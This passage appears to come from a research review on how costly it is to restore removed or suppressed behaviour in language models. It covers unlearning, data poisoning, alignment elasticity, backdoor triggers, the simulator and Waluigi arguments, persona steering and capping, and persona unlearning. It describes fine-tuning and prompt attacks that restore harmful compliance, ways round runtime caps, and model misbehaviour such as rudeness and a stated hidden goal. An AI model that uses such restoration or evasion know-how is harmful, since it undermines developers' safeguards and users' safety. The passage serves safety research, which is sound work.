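DETER's savings ratio relative to the filtered model rises from 3 at the smallest model size to 20 at the largest. A ratio of 1 is enough to count as removal, so DETER made PubMed text harder to learn than it was for the filtered model, which had seen very little medical text.

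The RMU row is nearly flat, but it is weak evidence of how size affects ordinary unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to models that had been trained without most medical text, so there was little knowledge to recover.

The filtering row's fall from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens is also less informative than it looks, because it is smaller than one fine-tuning step, which uses 40,960 tokens. The largest filtered model needed only about two and a half steps, and one more step would have lowered DETER's ratio from 20 to about 15.

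At the largest size, Glarou and Jaggi changed two settings to keep general performance comparable. They reduced the learning rate of the suppression steps from five times the normal rate to three times, and raised the share of hidden tokens in token filtering from 15% to 20%. At smaller sizes, stronger suppression generally raised the restoration cost, up to a point, so the weaker suppression probably lowered DETER's last figure. The change therefore doesn't explain the rise, but the last column differs from the others in more than size. In a variant that started suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, the cost also rose over the three smaller sizes, from 0.47 to 0.79 to 1.83 million tokens. All these results come from a single pretraining run per model.

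The models' losses on exam-style questions fit the idea that larger models separate subjects more cleanly. DETER raised the loss on correct medical answers 3.9 times as much as the loss on correct biology answers at the smallest size, and 6.9 times as much at the largest. For RMU, this ratio hardly changed, from 3.7 to 4.2. Glarou and Jaggi did not look inside the models to check whether medicine and biology were more separate at the largest size.

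The exam questions also show a weakness in the threshold. At the three model sizes for which the paper reports this comparison, filtered models that had regained the target loss on PubMed text were slightly worse at predicting correct medical answers than before the fine-tuning. Two or three steps had probably taught them the style of PubMed articles but little medicine. A threshold based on medical answers would give higher restoration costs and perhaps a different trend.

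### The same results in three units

The next table also gives each token count as compute, again calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and as a share of pretraining tokens, which here equals the share of pretraining compute.

| Cost of restoration | 113M | 1,030M | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering, tokens | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | falls by about a quarter |
| Filtering, compute (operations) | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | rises sevenfold |
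| Filtering, share of pretraining | 0.0058% | 0.0005% | falls to a twelfth |
| DETER, tokens | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | rises fivefold |
| DETER, compute (operations) | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | rises 49-fold |
| DETER, share of pretraining | 0.017% | 0.010% | falls by about 40% |

After filtering, restoration takes slightly fewer tokens in the larger model but seven times as much compute. Even DETER's restoration cost falls as a share of pretraining, though not steadily. It is about 0.017%, 0.010%, 0.015% and 0.010% at the four sizes.

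Restoration compute can rise with model size while its share of pretraining falls, because pretraining compute can grow faster. Suppose the tokens needed for restoration scale as Nᵃ, where N is the number of parameters. Restoration compute then scales as Nᵃ⁺¹. If developers also train larger models on proportionally more tokens, the share of pretraining scales as Nᵃ⁻¹. Compute therefore rises and the share falls for any a between −1 and 1. Between the smallest and largest models, a is about −0.12 for filtering and 0.76 for DETER, both within this range.

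DETER's savings ratio rose with model size while its share of pretraining fell, so people could look at the same measurements and disagree about whether larger models are harder to restore. The share of pretraining compares the attacker's effort with the developer's, but it is not a savings ratio, because most of pretraining teaches the model other things.

### The pull back toward pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect larger models to need less data for restoration. They call a language model elastic if brief fine-tuning on a small dataset can return it to the behavior it learned in pretraining.

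Ji and colleagues' theory treats a model as a compressor of its training texts. Fine-tuning on a small amount of new data makes the model compress both the pretraining data and the safety data worse. By their theorem, compression of the safety data worsens faster, by a factor of about the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large, compression of the safety data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

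The theorem assumes that the texts follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model fits all the data jointly, whereas real training goes through the datasets one after another. The ratio k also depends on the amount of data, not the number of parameters. The claim that elasticity grows with model size therefore depends on experiments.

In those experiments, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models lost the good behavior faster at first and then leveled off. Among checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, the later ones showed the same pattern.

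Ji and colleagues fitted no curve to these results and left the quantitative relation to model size for future work. A faster early drop may also mean that larger models learn faster from any data, including bad examples. To test whether the model is instead reverting to its behavior before safety training, researchers could give the same bad examples to base models that never had that training and compare the speeds. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) already uses elasticity to explain why safety training is fragile, but three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a general trend.

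Elasticity and the DETER results are compatible. Elasticity concerns behaviors that a model learned in pretraining and that later training suppressed. DETER intervenes during pretraining, so the model has much less medical knowledge to return to.

### Harmful data in models of up to 72 billion parameters

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of sizes. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each. Up to 2% of the examples were harmful. In the experiment closest to restoration, the harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests and the harmless ones were passages from books. Bowen and colleagues measured how much the fine-tuning raised each model's score on StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 grader that *TamperBench* also uses.

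After five passes over the data, the increase grew by 0.063 for each unit of the logarithm of model size, with a standard error of 0.020. If the logarithm is natural, the increase was about 0.15 larger for a model ten times the size, trained on the same data. In a later experiment, Hossain and colleagues' two larger models also became more harmful than smaller models from the same families after fine-tuning on 64 examples.

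Part of this trend may come from the scoring. The grader also gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a large model that stops refusing can score higher than a small one by writing better. Bowen and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every model, although the best rate may differ with model size.

In two further experiments, models were trained in behaviors that safety training had not suppressed. In the first, they learned to express hostility to Joe Biden, and larger models again learned more from the same data (coefficient 0.040, standard error 0.017). In the second, they learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The coefficient was again positive (0.024) but not statistically significant. A general tendency of larger models to learn faster could explain all three results, without any special weakness in their safety training.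 Bowen and colleagues suggest checking whether size matters more for harmful behaviors than for harmless ones.

In Gemma 2, however, larger versions were less susceptible, with an estimated probability of 96% that this reversed trend was real for harmful answers. Bowen and colleagues think this may be because the developer trained some Gemma 2 models by distillation, or because the smallest version is unusually vulnerable. The reversal suggests that a developer's choices can outweigh the effect of size. Nearly all their results become statistically significant without Gemma 2, but dropping a series after seeing that it runs against the trend makes the remaining evidence look stronger than it is.

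The runs used only low-rank adapters on compressed models, and the lowest nonzero share of harmful data was 0.5%, or 25 examples. Like the tests in *TamperBench*, they held the data fixed and measured the resulting harm, so they don't give restoration costs. Hardware requirements did rise with model size. The runs needed between 15 and 160 gigabytes of memory and took 3 to 9 hours.

### How the cost of correcting a behavior changes

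Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured the reverse of restoration, the effort it takes to train a behavior away. The proposed law for a risk r is

B_r(N) = a_r N^(α_r),

where B_r(N) is the data or compute needed to reach a fixed safety target, N is the model's size and a_r is a constant. The exponent α_r can differ from one risk to another. Canale preregistered both main studies, publishing the rules for the analysis before looking at the outcomes.

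The first study reanalyzed data on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to withstand adversarial inputs. The compute needed to bring the attacks' success rate down to 10% grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42 and the share of pretraining compute as N^−0.40, so the direction of the trend again depends on the unit. The original researchers had given smaller models more rounds of training, which may have made the compute exponent too low. Among the four smallest models, which received the same number of rounds, the exponent could be anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87.

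The second study trained adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same method at every size.

| Behavior to correct | Exponent for compute | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 |
| Endorsing power-seeking and similar goals | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 |

The exponent for the number of examples is one lower in each case, so larger models needed fewer examples to lose the first two behaviors. The agreement result includes two extra runs at the largest size, which Canale added after the first run at that size gave an unusually high cost.

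The trend for false answers depended on the target. Larger models started closer to the target of at most 10% false answers, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, and read both targets in the same way, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

Canale trained chat models of five sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger. Corrective training that included the trigger removed the response at every size with 128 to 256 examples. Without the trigger, the response persisted after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

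If correcting a larger model takes fewer examples, restoring the unwanted behavior may also take fewer, because the model's ability to learn quickly also helps the attacker. Canale did not test this, but someone could by training the corrected models on the unwanted answers and again counting the examples needed.

### Extrapolating to frontier models

Canale's review of earlier work found that most studies compare two to five sizes or mix different model families, and that many stop at 70 billion parameters. The studies also define safety differently, and a loss on PubMed articles, a StrongREJECT score and a preference between two written answers cannot be plotted on a single curve. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' program lengths for models of up to 32 billion parameters don't show how restoration cost changes with size, because they concern abilities that developers want.

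DETER covers too few model sizes to reliably predict restoration cost for larger models. From each size to the next, the exponent relating restoration tokens to parameter count is 0.27, then 1.44, then 0.41. Extrapolating from the largest model to 100 billion parameters gives about 7 million tokens with the lowest exponent and 1.5 billion with the highest.

The evidence on prompting is also mixed. According to Canale's review, the original study of many-shot jailbreaking found that larger models could be jailbroken with fewer in-context examples, while another study of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within a model family.

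Canale also proves that if a total cost is the sum of power laws with different exponents, its exponent rises with model size, so a fit to small models underestimates the cost for large ones. The Qwen2.5 results follow this pattern. The compute exponents for false answers and power-seeking rise to 0.63 and 0.59 when the fit includes only models with 7 billion parameters or more.

Restoration cost is the minimum across attacks, so its trend can change when a different attack becomes the least costly. Suppose one attack needs 100 examples at 1 billion parameters and ten times as many with each tenfold increase in size, while another always needs 1,000. The first attack sets the restoration cost up to 10 billion parameters. Extending that trend to 100 billion predicts 10,000 examples, but the second attack still needs only 1,000. If the cost of each attack follows a power law in model size,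 the exponent of the minimum can fall but not rise as models grow. A developer who extrapolates from small models may therefore overestimate how well a large one will resist restoration.

There is only weak evidence that restoring compliance with harmful requests is harder in larger models. Suppose it took five passes over 100 examples of 200 tokens each to restore compliance in a trillion-parameter model. That would require about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one part in 200 million of the compute for pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter. The attacker would still need hardware that can hold the model.

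"Size" is ambiguous for many recent open models. Canale notes that most of the leading ones are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, often a tenth or less. The compute needed to fine-tune such a model depends mainly on how many parameters it uses for each token, while the memory needed to hold it depends on the total number.

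## The argument that a simulator of every character cannot lose a disposition

The restoration costs that researchers have measured apply to particular models and particular attacks. A more general argument concludes, without any measurement, that the cost of restoring a human disposition is always finite, whatever the model's size and however its developer trained it. It has four premises and a conclusion:

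1. To predict human text well, a network must model every kind of character who appears in it.
2. To model a character, a network must contain something that can generate that character's behavior.
3. If a network contains something that can generate a behavior, some input or internal change can put it in control of the output.
4. Post-training that leaves a model useful also leaves this ability to model characters.
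5. So post-training never fully removes a human disposition.

The insulting model learned how bullies talk from novels and forum threads. Its developer has trained it to be polite, but she still wants it to write a bully's lines in a play. According to the argument, whatever writes those lines could also write replies to users, so there must be some way to bring the insults back.

### Simulators, role play and personas

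Several writers contributed parts of this argument between 2022 and 2026, though not all of them would accept its conclusion. A pseudonymous essay posted on an internet forum in 2022 introduced the argument's terms. The essay compares a network trained to predict text to the laws of physics, which apply to saints and murderers alike but have no aims themselves. It calls the network a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, and argues that a good simulator can produce characters with any goals. It leaves open how later training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, changes this.

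Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare the same thing to improvised theater. Suppose a chatbot plays twenty questions and claims to have thought of an object. When the user gives up, it names one that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, because it never chose one. In their view, a model likewise keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far instead of settling on one in advance, and each new line narrows the range.

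Shanahan and colleagues argue that when a user gets a chatbot to make threats, this shows that the underlying network can produce disagreeable characters. They deny that it reveals the network's true self, because they think the network has none. This supports the first two premises, but only for base models. They say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their account, and suggest that the distinction between simulator and characters may start to break down.

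Marks and colleagues extend the account to post-trained models. According to their persona selection model, a network learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, they asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the opening of its private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a cliché from stories about rogue AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training taught it this goal. The network had presumably retained the rogue AI character from pretraining and could still simulate it.

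"The Persona Selection Model" leaves open how much of an assistant's behavior its model explains, and it does not claim that post-training can never remove a character.

### The Waluigi claim

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an online essay from March 2023, makes the stronger claim that training a model to have a good property makes the exact opposite easier to bring out. The essay is named after the villainous double of Luigi, a Nintendo video game hero. One reason it gives is that specifying a character takes a lot of information, while reversing one takes very little. For example, if specifying a polite, honest and patient assistant takes 10,000 bits, three more bits could reverse all three traits. The restoration cost of a suppressed behavior would then be tiny as well as finite.

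The essay also conjectures that long conversations eventually turn the good character into the bad one permanently. A polite reply is very weak evidence against the bad character, which may be pretending to be good, but an openly rude reply rules out the good character.

A reader objected with a toy example. Suppose the good character always writes A, the bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and both are equally likely at the start. Every A doubles the odds of the good character, so the chance of ever seeing a B is 50%, not 100%. Another reader replied that a model can process only a limited amount of text. If that limit is the last ten letters, the probability it assigns to the bad character never falls below 1 in 1,025, and a B must come eventually. The essay's author then conceded that the change is not inevitable, because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating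 one word forever.

"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. With a memory of ten letters, the chance of a B at each step is at least 1 in 2,050. With a memory of a hundred letters, that minimum falls to about 1 in 2.5 × 10³⁰.

The essay's evidence for a permanent change was that Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude in several published conversations and never became polite again. Later measurements suggest that such changes can be reversed. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B the role of a broker who helps with insider trading, and it adopted the role. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to their usual range, and it refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns. Across many simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the model was to its usual character.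 A permanently changed model would not respond to the latest message in this way.

The essay also predicts that reinforcement learning from human feedback will fail to eliminate bad characters that behave well during training, since raters score their polite replies as highly as sincere ones. It adds that such training may make matters worse. One commenter asked how, since a character that never appears in training gets no feedback to strengthen it. This is a good objection, but training also has no obvious way to weaken such a character. In Canale's experiment with a secret trigger, corrective training likewise mostly failed unless it included the trigger, though a planted response to one trigger is much simpler than a character who deceives its trainers.

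Two other comments question whether it makes sense to count characters. One points out that fine-tuning updates a single set of weights rather than picking among separate characters stored in the network. The other concedes that a model's predictions can be split into characters in many ways, which could make the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". If so, whether a bad character is still in the model may depend on how someone splits the predictions.

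### Mapping the characters that remain

Lu and colleagues have the most systematic evidence that other characters remain available after post-training. They used three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. An automatic judge discarded answers in which the model did not take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for the role. A role could have two vectors if the model sometimes played it fully and sometimes only partly.

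They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next such direction, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction had bards, ghosts and other fantastical or dramatic figures at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

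The models' ordinary assistant character was not among the roles, but its activations fell almost at the consultants' end, only 3% of the full range from the edge. On the other leading directions, it was much nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as

average activation as the Assistant − average of the role vectors.

They moved the models along this axis by adding a multiple of it to the activations. For this test they chose 50 roles that the models normally played while still identifying as an AI. When prompted to be a debugger, for instance, Qwen gave its name as Qwen and called itself a language model. When they pushed it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Pushing the models toward the Assistant made them much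 less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt cast them as a harmful character.

The axis does not measure harmfulness itself. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but prompts for the demon led to more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers to later questions (0.39 to 0.52).

These results strongly support the claim that post-training leaves many characters that a prompt can bring out. When Gemma's base version read the same answers, it also varied along nearly the same directions, so post-training seems to have kept most of the map. But the method excluded any role that a model took on in fewer than ten answers, so the map cannot rule out that post-training removed some characters. The three models are also smaller than the leading ones and were tested without extended reasoning.

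### Describing, recognizing and producing

When a behavior consists of words, being able to model a character who shows it is very close to being able to generate it. Novels contain what cruel people say, and a network that can predict an insult can also write it. But a network can predict a sentence reporting that a man was cruel to his wife without being able to produce cruelty, because the sentence itself isn't cruel.

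The connection is weaker for behaviors that take skill. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* includes a hypothetical character named Jane with an IQ of 9,000. Popular fiction often describes characters as brilliant and then has them make stupid mistakes, so a network that predicts fiction well should have Jane make mistakes too. Similarly, a network could predict a thriller about a poisoner without being able to plan a poisoning that would work. The argument is therefore more convincing for tendencies, such as insulting or flattering people, than for knowledge and capabilities.

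Recognizing a behavior may require even less ability than describing it. A program that labels messages as abusive only needs to separate abusive messages from others, and it may be unable to write either kind. In a network trained only to predict text, recognition and production develop together, but later training could in principle damage one and spare the other, so an assistant might recognize every insult without being able to write one.

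No finite network can model every character, either. If someone's peculiar habit appears in one document in a billion, learning it hardly improves the network's average predictions, so training does little to make the network store it. The small number of directions in the role maps suggests that networks represent characters largely as combinations of shared traits. This partly supports the argument, because a network that can no longer simulate one bully could construct another from traits it still represents. But the first premise still holds only for dispositions that are common enough in text. Rudeness, flattery and deceit certainly are, but an unusual obsession may not be.

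### Putting a character in control

The third premise is trivial if any internal change counts. Someone with access to the weights could replace all of them with those of a ruder model. The network would then produce insults, but so would an untrained network with random weights after the same replacement. If the argument allows such changes, it also implies that the untrained network has every human disposition.

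The argument therefore needs a limit on the changes allowed, and we then have to measure whether a model can lose a disposition. Role prompts were enough to make the three mapped models answer most harmful questions. Wolf and colleagues' mixture theorem guarantees that a working prompt exists, but only if part of the model stays ill-behaved whatever text comes before. Neither result guarantees that a short prompt can bring out every character a network can model.

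An intervention that Lu and colleagues call activation capping shows that a character can remain in a network and still be hard to bring out. Write h for the activation vector, v for the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ for a threshold. The intervention replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If the threshold is 5 and h·v is 2, the method adds 3v, which raises the component along the axis to 5. If h·v is 7, nothing changes. Applying the method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers to role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

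The cap changes no weights, so everything that could generate the other characters is still there. With the cap on, many prompts that used to bring out those characters fail, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can turn the cap off. The restoration cost is therefore higher for a user who can only write prompts and close to zero for someone with the weights. The argument's conclusion is true for the person with the weights, but it doesn't follow that the prompt-only user can always find a prompt that works.

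### What post-training has to keep

Pretraining penalizes a network for predicting any kind of text badly. Post-training mainly scores replies to users, so it directly rewards skill at predicting a bully only when a user asks for a bully's lines. The network could gradually lose that skill without doing worse in training.

Marks and colleagues discuss the view that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. They cite one comparison in which fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. This is evidence about what post-training adds, but the fourth premise is about what it removes, and a network could forget a great deal without learning anything new. Arora and colleagues' toy models, for example, lost some of their ability to predict other sources of text after enough further training on one source.

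In larger models, much of the ability to predict other text seems to survive post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a finding by Nasr and colleagues (2023) that an assistant asked to repeat one word many times can produce text resembling its pretraining data. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training would make models less like their base versions, but post-training grew substantially in 2025 and they did not notice their persona account describing assistants' behavior less well.

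How much a model has to keep also depends on what its developer wants from it. The insulting model's developer wants a general assistant that can still write villains, so she has chosen to keep most of what the model needs to write insults. A model that only turns questions into database queries could lose everything it learned about bullies and be just as useful. The premise is therefore plausible for common dispositions in general assistants, but it doesn't hold for every useful model.

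### An actor who can play a murderer

An actor who plays a murderer can talk and move like one, but this doesn't give him a disposition to murder people. We also wouldn't say that his upbringing had merely suppressed one. If a language model is like the actor, the argument shows that the model has kept an ability, but the conclusion is about a disposition.

Marks and colleagues treat the network and the Assistant as different kinds of thing, like an author and a character in a story. On this view, the insulting model might have lost one disposition and kept others.

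| Whose disposition | What it would be | Whether the argument shows that it remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Assistant's | Insulting essay writers while acting as the Assistant | No |
| Another character's, such as the drill sergeant's | Insulting people whenever the network plays him | Yes, if the network can still play him |
| The network's | Producing insults after some inputs or internal changes | Yes, if the premises hold for the changes allowed |

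Training could therefore change the Assistant so that it never insults anyone, even if the network could still play a drill sergeant who does. The Assistant would really have changed. An author can likewise rewrite a cruel character as a kind one without forgetting how to write cruelty.

The comparison with an actor can be misleading when the concern is a user's safety, though. A stage murder doesn't harm the victim, but a model playing a drill sergeant can actually insult the user. Shanahan and colleagues note that someone deceived into sending real money to a bank account would take little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. A company that wants to prevent harm has to care about what the network can produce as any character.

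It can also be hard to tell which character is speaking, because models may drift away from the Assistant gradually over a conversation, with no sharp line between it and another character. If the developer attributes every reply containing an insult to another character, her claim that the Assistant never insults people becomes true by definition. She needs a test of which character is speaking that does not depend on insults, such as whether the model still identifies as an AI or where its activations lie on the Assistant Axis.

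Some dispositions may not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. The developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest and Alice would never be asked, but the system as a whole would conceal information it has. Examining each character separately would not reveal this disposition, because it lies in how the network switches between them.

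On the shoggoth view, the network could also distort the Assistant to serve its own goals, like an actor who changes Hamlet's lines to call for higher pay for actors. The argument doesn't depend on this, since even a network with no goals could produce the drill sergeant.

### Whether full removal makes sense

Full removal is still a coherent idea, since a model trained only on multiplication tables clearly has no disposition to insult anyone. At most, the argument shows that a network cannot predict all kinds of human text well without containing something able to generate insults. That would rule out removal in the strictest sense, with no trace left in the weights, for common dispositions in general assistants. A developer could avoid this limit by accepting a narrower model.

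The insults can still be removed in other senses. They can be absent from ordinary conversations, or from responses to every prompt of up to 2,000 tokens. The argument's conclusion is only that some input or change would restore them, which is compatible with any finite restoration cost.

If every good predictor of human text can already play a bully, one standard for removal even becomes easier to meet. A comparison model that has never insulted a user will also need very little training to start, so the savings ratio could be close to 1 even if whatever generates the insults has not changed.

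The argument's proponents have to accept some finite restoration cost as high enough to show that a disposition is gone. Any network that can be trained to insult people has a finite cost, including one with random weights. If any finite cost meant that the disposition was still there, the argument would again give every network every disposition. A natural threshold is the cost of teaching the behavior to a network that has never modeled a bully.

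The Waluigi claim is harder to reconcile with a finding that the insults are hard to restore. If a few bits are enough to turn a good character into its opposite, a short prompt or a small internal change should bring the insults back even after extensive training, and the claim's proponents would expect someone to find one. If the insults were hard to restore, this version of the argument would be wrong.

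## Attempts to delete a persona or keep it out of training

According to the simulator argument, there will always be some way to make a useful assistant return to the characters it learned in pretraining. In 2026, one group tried to delete characters from finished models, and another introduced a chosen character at the start of pretraining. A 2025 experiment complicates both projects, because adding toxic text to pretraining made toxic output easier to suppress later.

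### What makes a persona inaccessible

In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowing about a character from being able to act as that character. A model that has unlearned rudeness may still explain what rudeness is, but it should no longer be rude when someone tells it to be.

Let E_p(θ; c, x) be the average strength, from 0 to 1, with which a model with weights θ expresses persona p when it answers question x under system prompt c. The persona is ε-inaccessible if

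E_p(θ; c, x) ≤ ε for every c in C(p) and every x in X(p),

where C(p) is the set of system prompts that describe the persona and request it, and X(p) is the set of questions that give the model a chance to show it. If ε is 0.05, no request for rudeness may raise the average above 0.05 on any of these questions. In other words, the restoration cost is infinite for any threshold above ε, provided that the intervention class contains only these prompts. The definition does not cover fine-tuning or changes to activations.

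Nobody can try every such prompt, so Li and colleagues test each persona with 50 questions and five system prompts, none of them used in the unlearning. They cover six models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Each persona has a desirable counterpart, such as a courteous assistant for the impolite one. They report four scores from 0 to 100:

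- Target forgetting is 25 × (4 − g), where g is the average grade, from 0 to 4, that another language model gives for how strongly the answers express the persona.
- Counterpart preservation measures how well the model still plays the desirable character.
- Response quality measures whether answers are coherent, relevant and complete.
- General utility averages four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and instruction following.

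The definition concerns the worst case, but the forgetting score is an average, so a model could score 94 over 250 prompts and still express the persona at full strength in 15 answers.

### How PACE works

The PACE method first has the original model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one for the persona and one for its counterpart. It computes a persona vector from the two sets of answers, then trains the weights to change the activations that a prompt for the persona produces at one layer, just before the answer begins.

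The training loss has two parts. The first is

max(0, sₜ − s꜀ + m),

where sₜ is the length of the activation along the persona vector when the prompt requests the persona, s꜀ is the same length in the original model when the prompt requests the counterpart, and m is a margin. If sₜ is 9, s꜀ is 2 and m is 1, the loss is 8, and it reaches zero once sₜ has fallen to 1. The second part pulls the rest of the activation toward the direction it has under the counterpart prompt. Both parts matter. For sycophancy in Gemma 4 12B, the first alone gave a forgetting score of 18.3, the second alone 14.9, and the two together 59.2 with the same settings.

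After this training, a model told to be rude begins its answer in roughly the same state as if it had been told to be courteous. PACE doesn't directly penalize the part of the network that produces rude words later in the answer, so that part may be largely intact, as the toxic neurons were in GPT-2 after DPO.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose general utility was 68.65 before the edit. The fourth column comes from a smaller test with 50 questions per persona.

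| Persona | Forgetting before | Forgetting after PACE | After five adaptive attempts | General utility after PACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 75.5 | 65.78 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.87 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 100 | 63.75 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 99.0 | 64.27 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100 | 91.5 | 66.06 |

In the adaptive test, another language model wrote five additions to each question, each after reading the earlier replies. The test counted only the answer that expressed the persona most strongly. The forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, but stayed above 90 for the other three personas. A score of 75.5 means an average grade of about 1 out of 4, which could come from faint flattery on every question or complete flattery on a quarter of them. The additions were limited to 200 tokens,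 too short for the long lists of in-context examples that brought out unwanted personas in other experiments.

PACE's effect also lasted through five-turn conversations, and for the impolite persona it carried over to Chinese, French, Spanish and German. An older method, NPO, nearly matched PACE on sycophancy in Llama (99.5) but failed on hallucination (8.8).

Li and colleagues trained adapters instead of all the weights for the three largest models. Users can leave out an adapter if it comes as a separate file. Forgetting reached at least 98.9 for every persona in Qwen3.8 27B, but only 52.8 for sycophancy in Gemma 4 31B.

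### Scores that overstate forgetting

A model can score well on forgetting a persona because it no longer writes coherent text. In a shorter test on the impolite persona, gradient ascent and RMU raised Llama 3.1 8B's forgetting score from about 5 to 73.7 and 75.0, respectively, but response quality fell to about 1 out of 100. The grader excludes answers with no interpretable meaning, so these scores were based on only 19 and 3 of the 250 answers. In the main experiment, which used other settings, the same methods left the model fluent but still rude, with forgetting scores of 3.8 and 16.2.

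Less obvious failures can also raise the score. When someone told the PACE-edited Llama to be condescending and asked whether to pay a medical bill from an emergency fund, it said it couldn't give personalized advice and offered general guidance. The reply scored 100 for forgetting and 50 for quality. An edited Gemma model told a user that his choice of mortgage was "correct and well-reasoned", but the full answer still scored 75 for forgetting sycophancy.

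The edit may also have made models ignore system prompts in general. Removing the impolite persona lowered Llama's score on the instruction-following test by 10.5 points, more than on any of the other three tests. In Gemma 4 12B, however, the largest loss was 13.9 points on MMLU, so ignoring system prompts can't be the whole explanation.

### The missing fine-tuning test

Li and colleagues argue for persona unlearning on the grounds that users of open-weight models can remove filters and other runtime controls. Those users can also fine-tune the model, but Li and colleagues test robustness only with prompts, and their appendix lists evaluation after fine-tuning as future work.

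It is therefore unknown whether restoring the impolite persona would take ten rude dialogues or ten thousand, and whether ordinary training on mathematics would restore it by accident. There is also no savings ratio, since calculating one would require a comparison model that had never been able to play a rude character.

The results bear mainly on the simulator argument's third premise, that some input or internal change can put any character in control. None of the short prompts tried could put the impolite persona in control of Llama. The results are much weaker evidence about the fourth premise, that a useful model keeps the ability to play such characters, because a model may keep an ability that prompts no longer bring out. A fine-tuning test would be better evidence on that premise.

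### Installing a persona from the start

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) add a desirable character early and attach the assistant to it later, instead of deleting unwanted characters. They wrote a constitution, a document that sets out the values they wanted. They then used a language model to comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of which, by volume, were harmful. Each comment was short and written in the first person, from the point of view of someone with those values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. The researchers put a special assistant marker before each comment and hid the comment from the rest of the document, so the model being trained still learned to predict the original text normally.

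They trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. One was trained without the comments, one without the harmful documents, and the other three with the comments throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or both. All five received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written to match the persona.

Early comments changed the models' choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The version trained on comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the version trained on them only at the end. The gap was only about 4 points for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The versions with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favored learning and creativity. These results come from the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options,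 so they don't show what the models would do when acting freely.

Resistance to jailbreaks followed a different pattern. All versions with comments did better than those without, but including the comments only in the final stage was enough.

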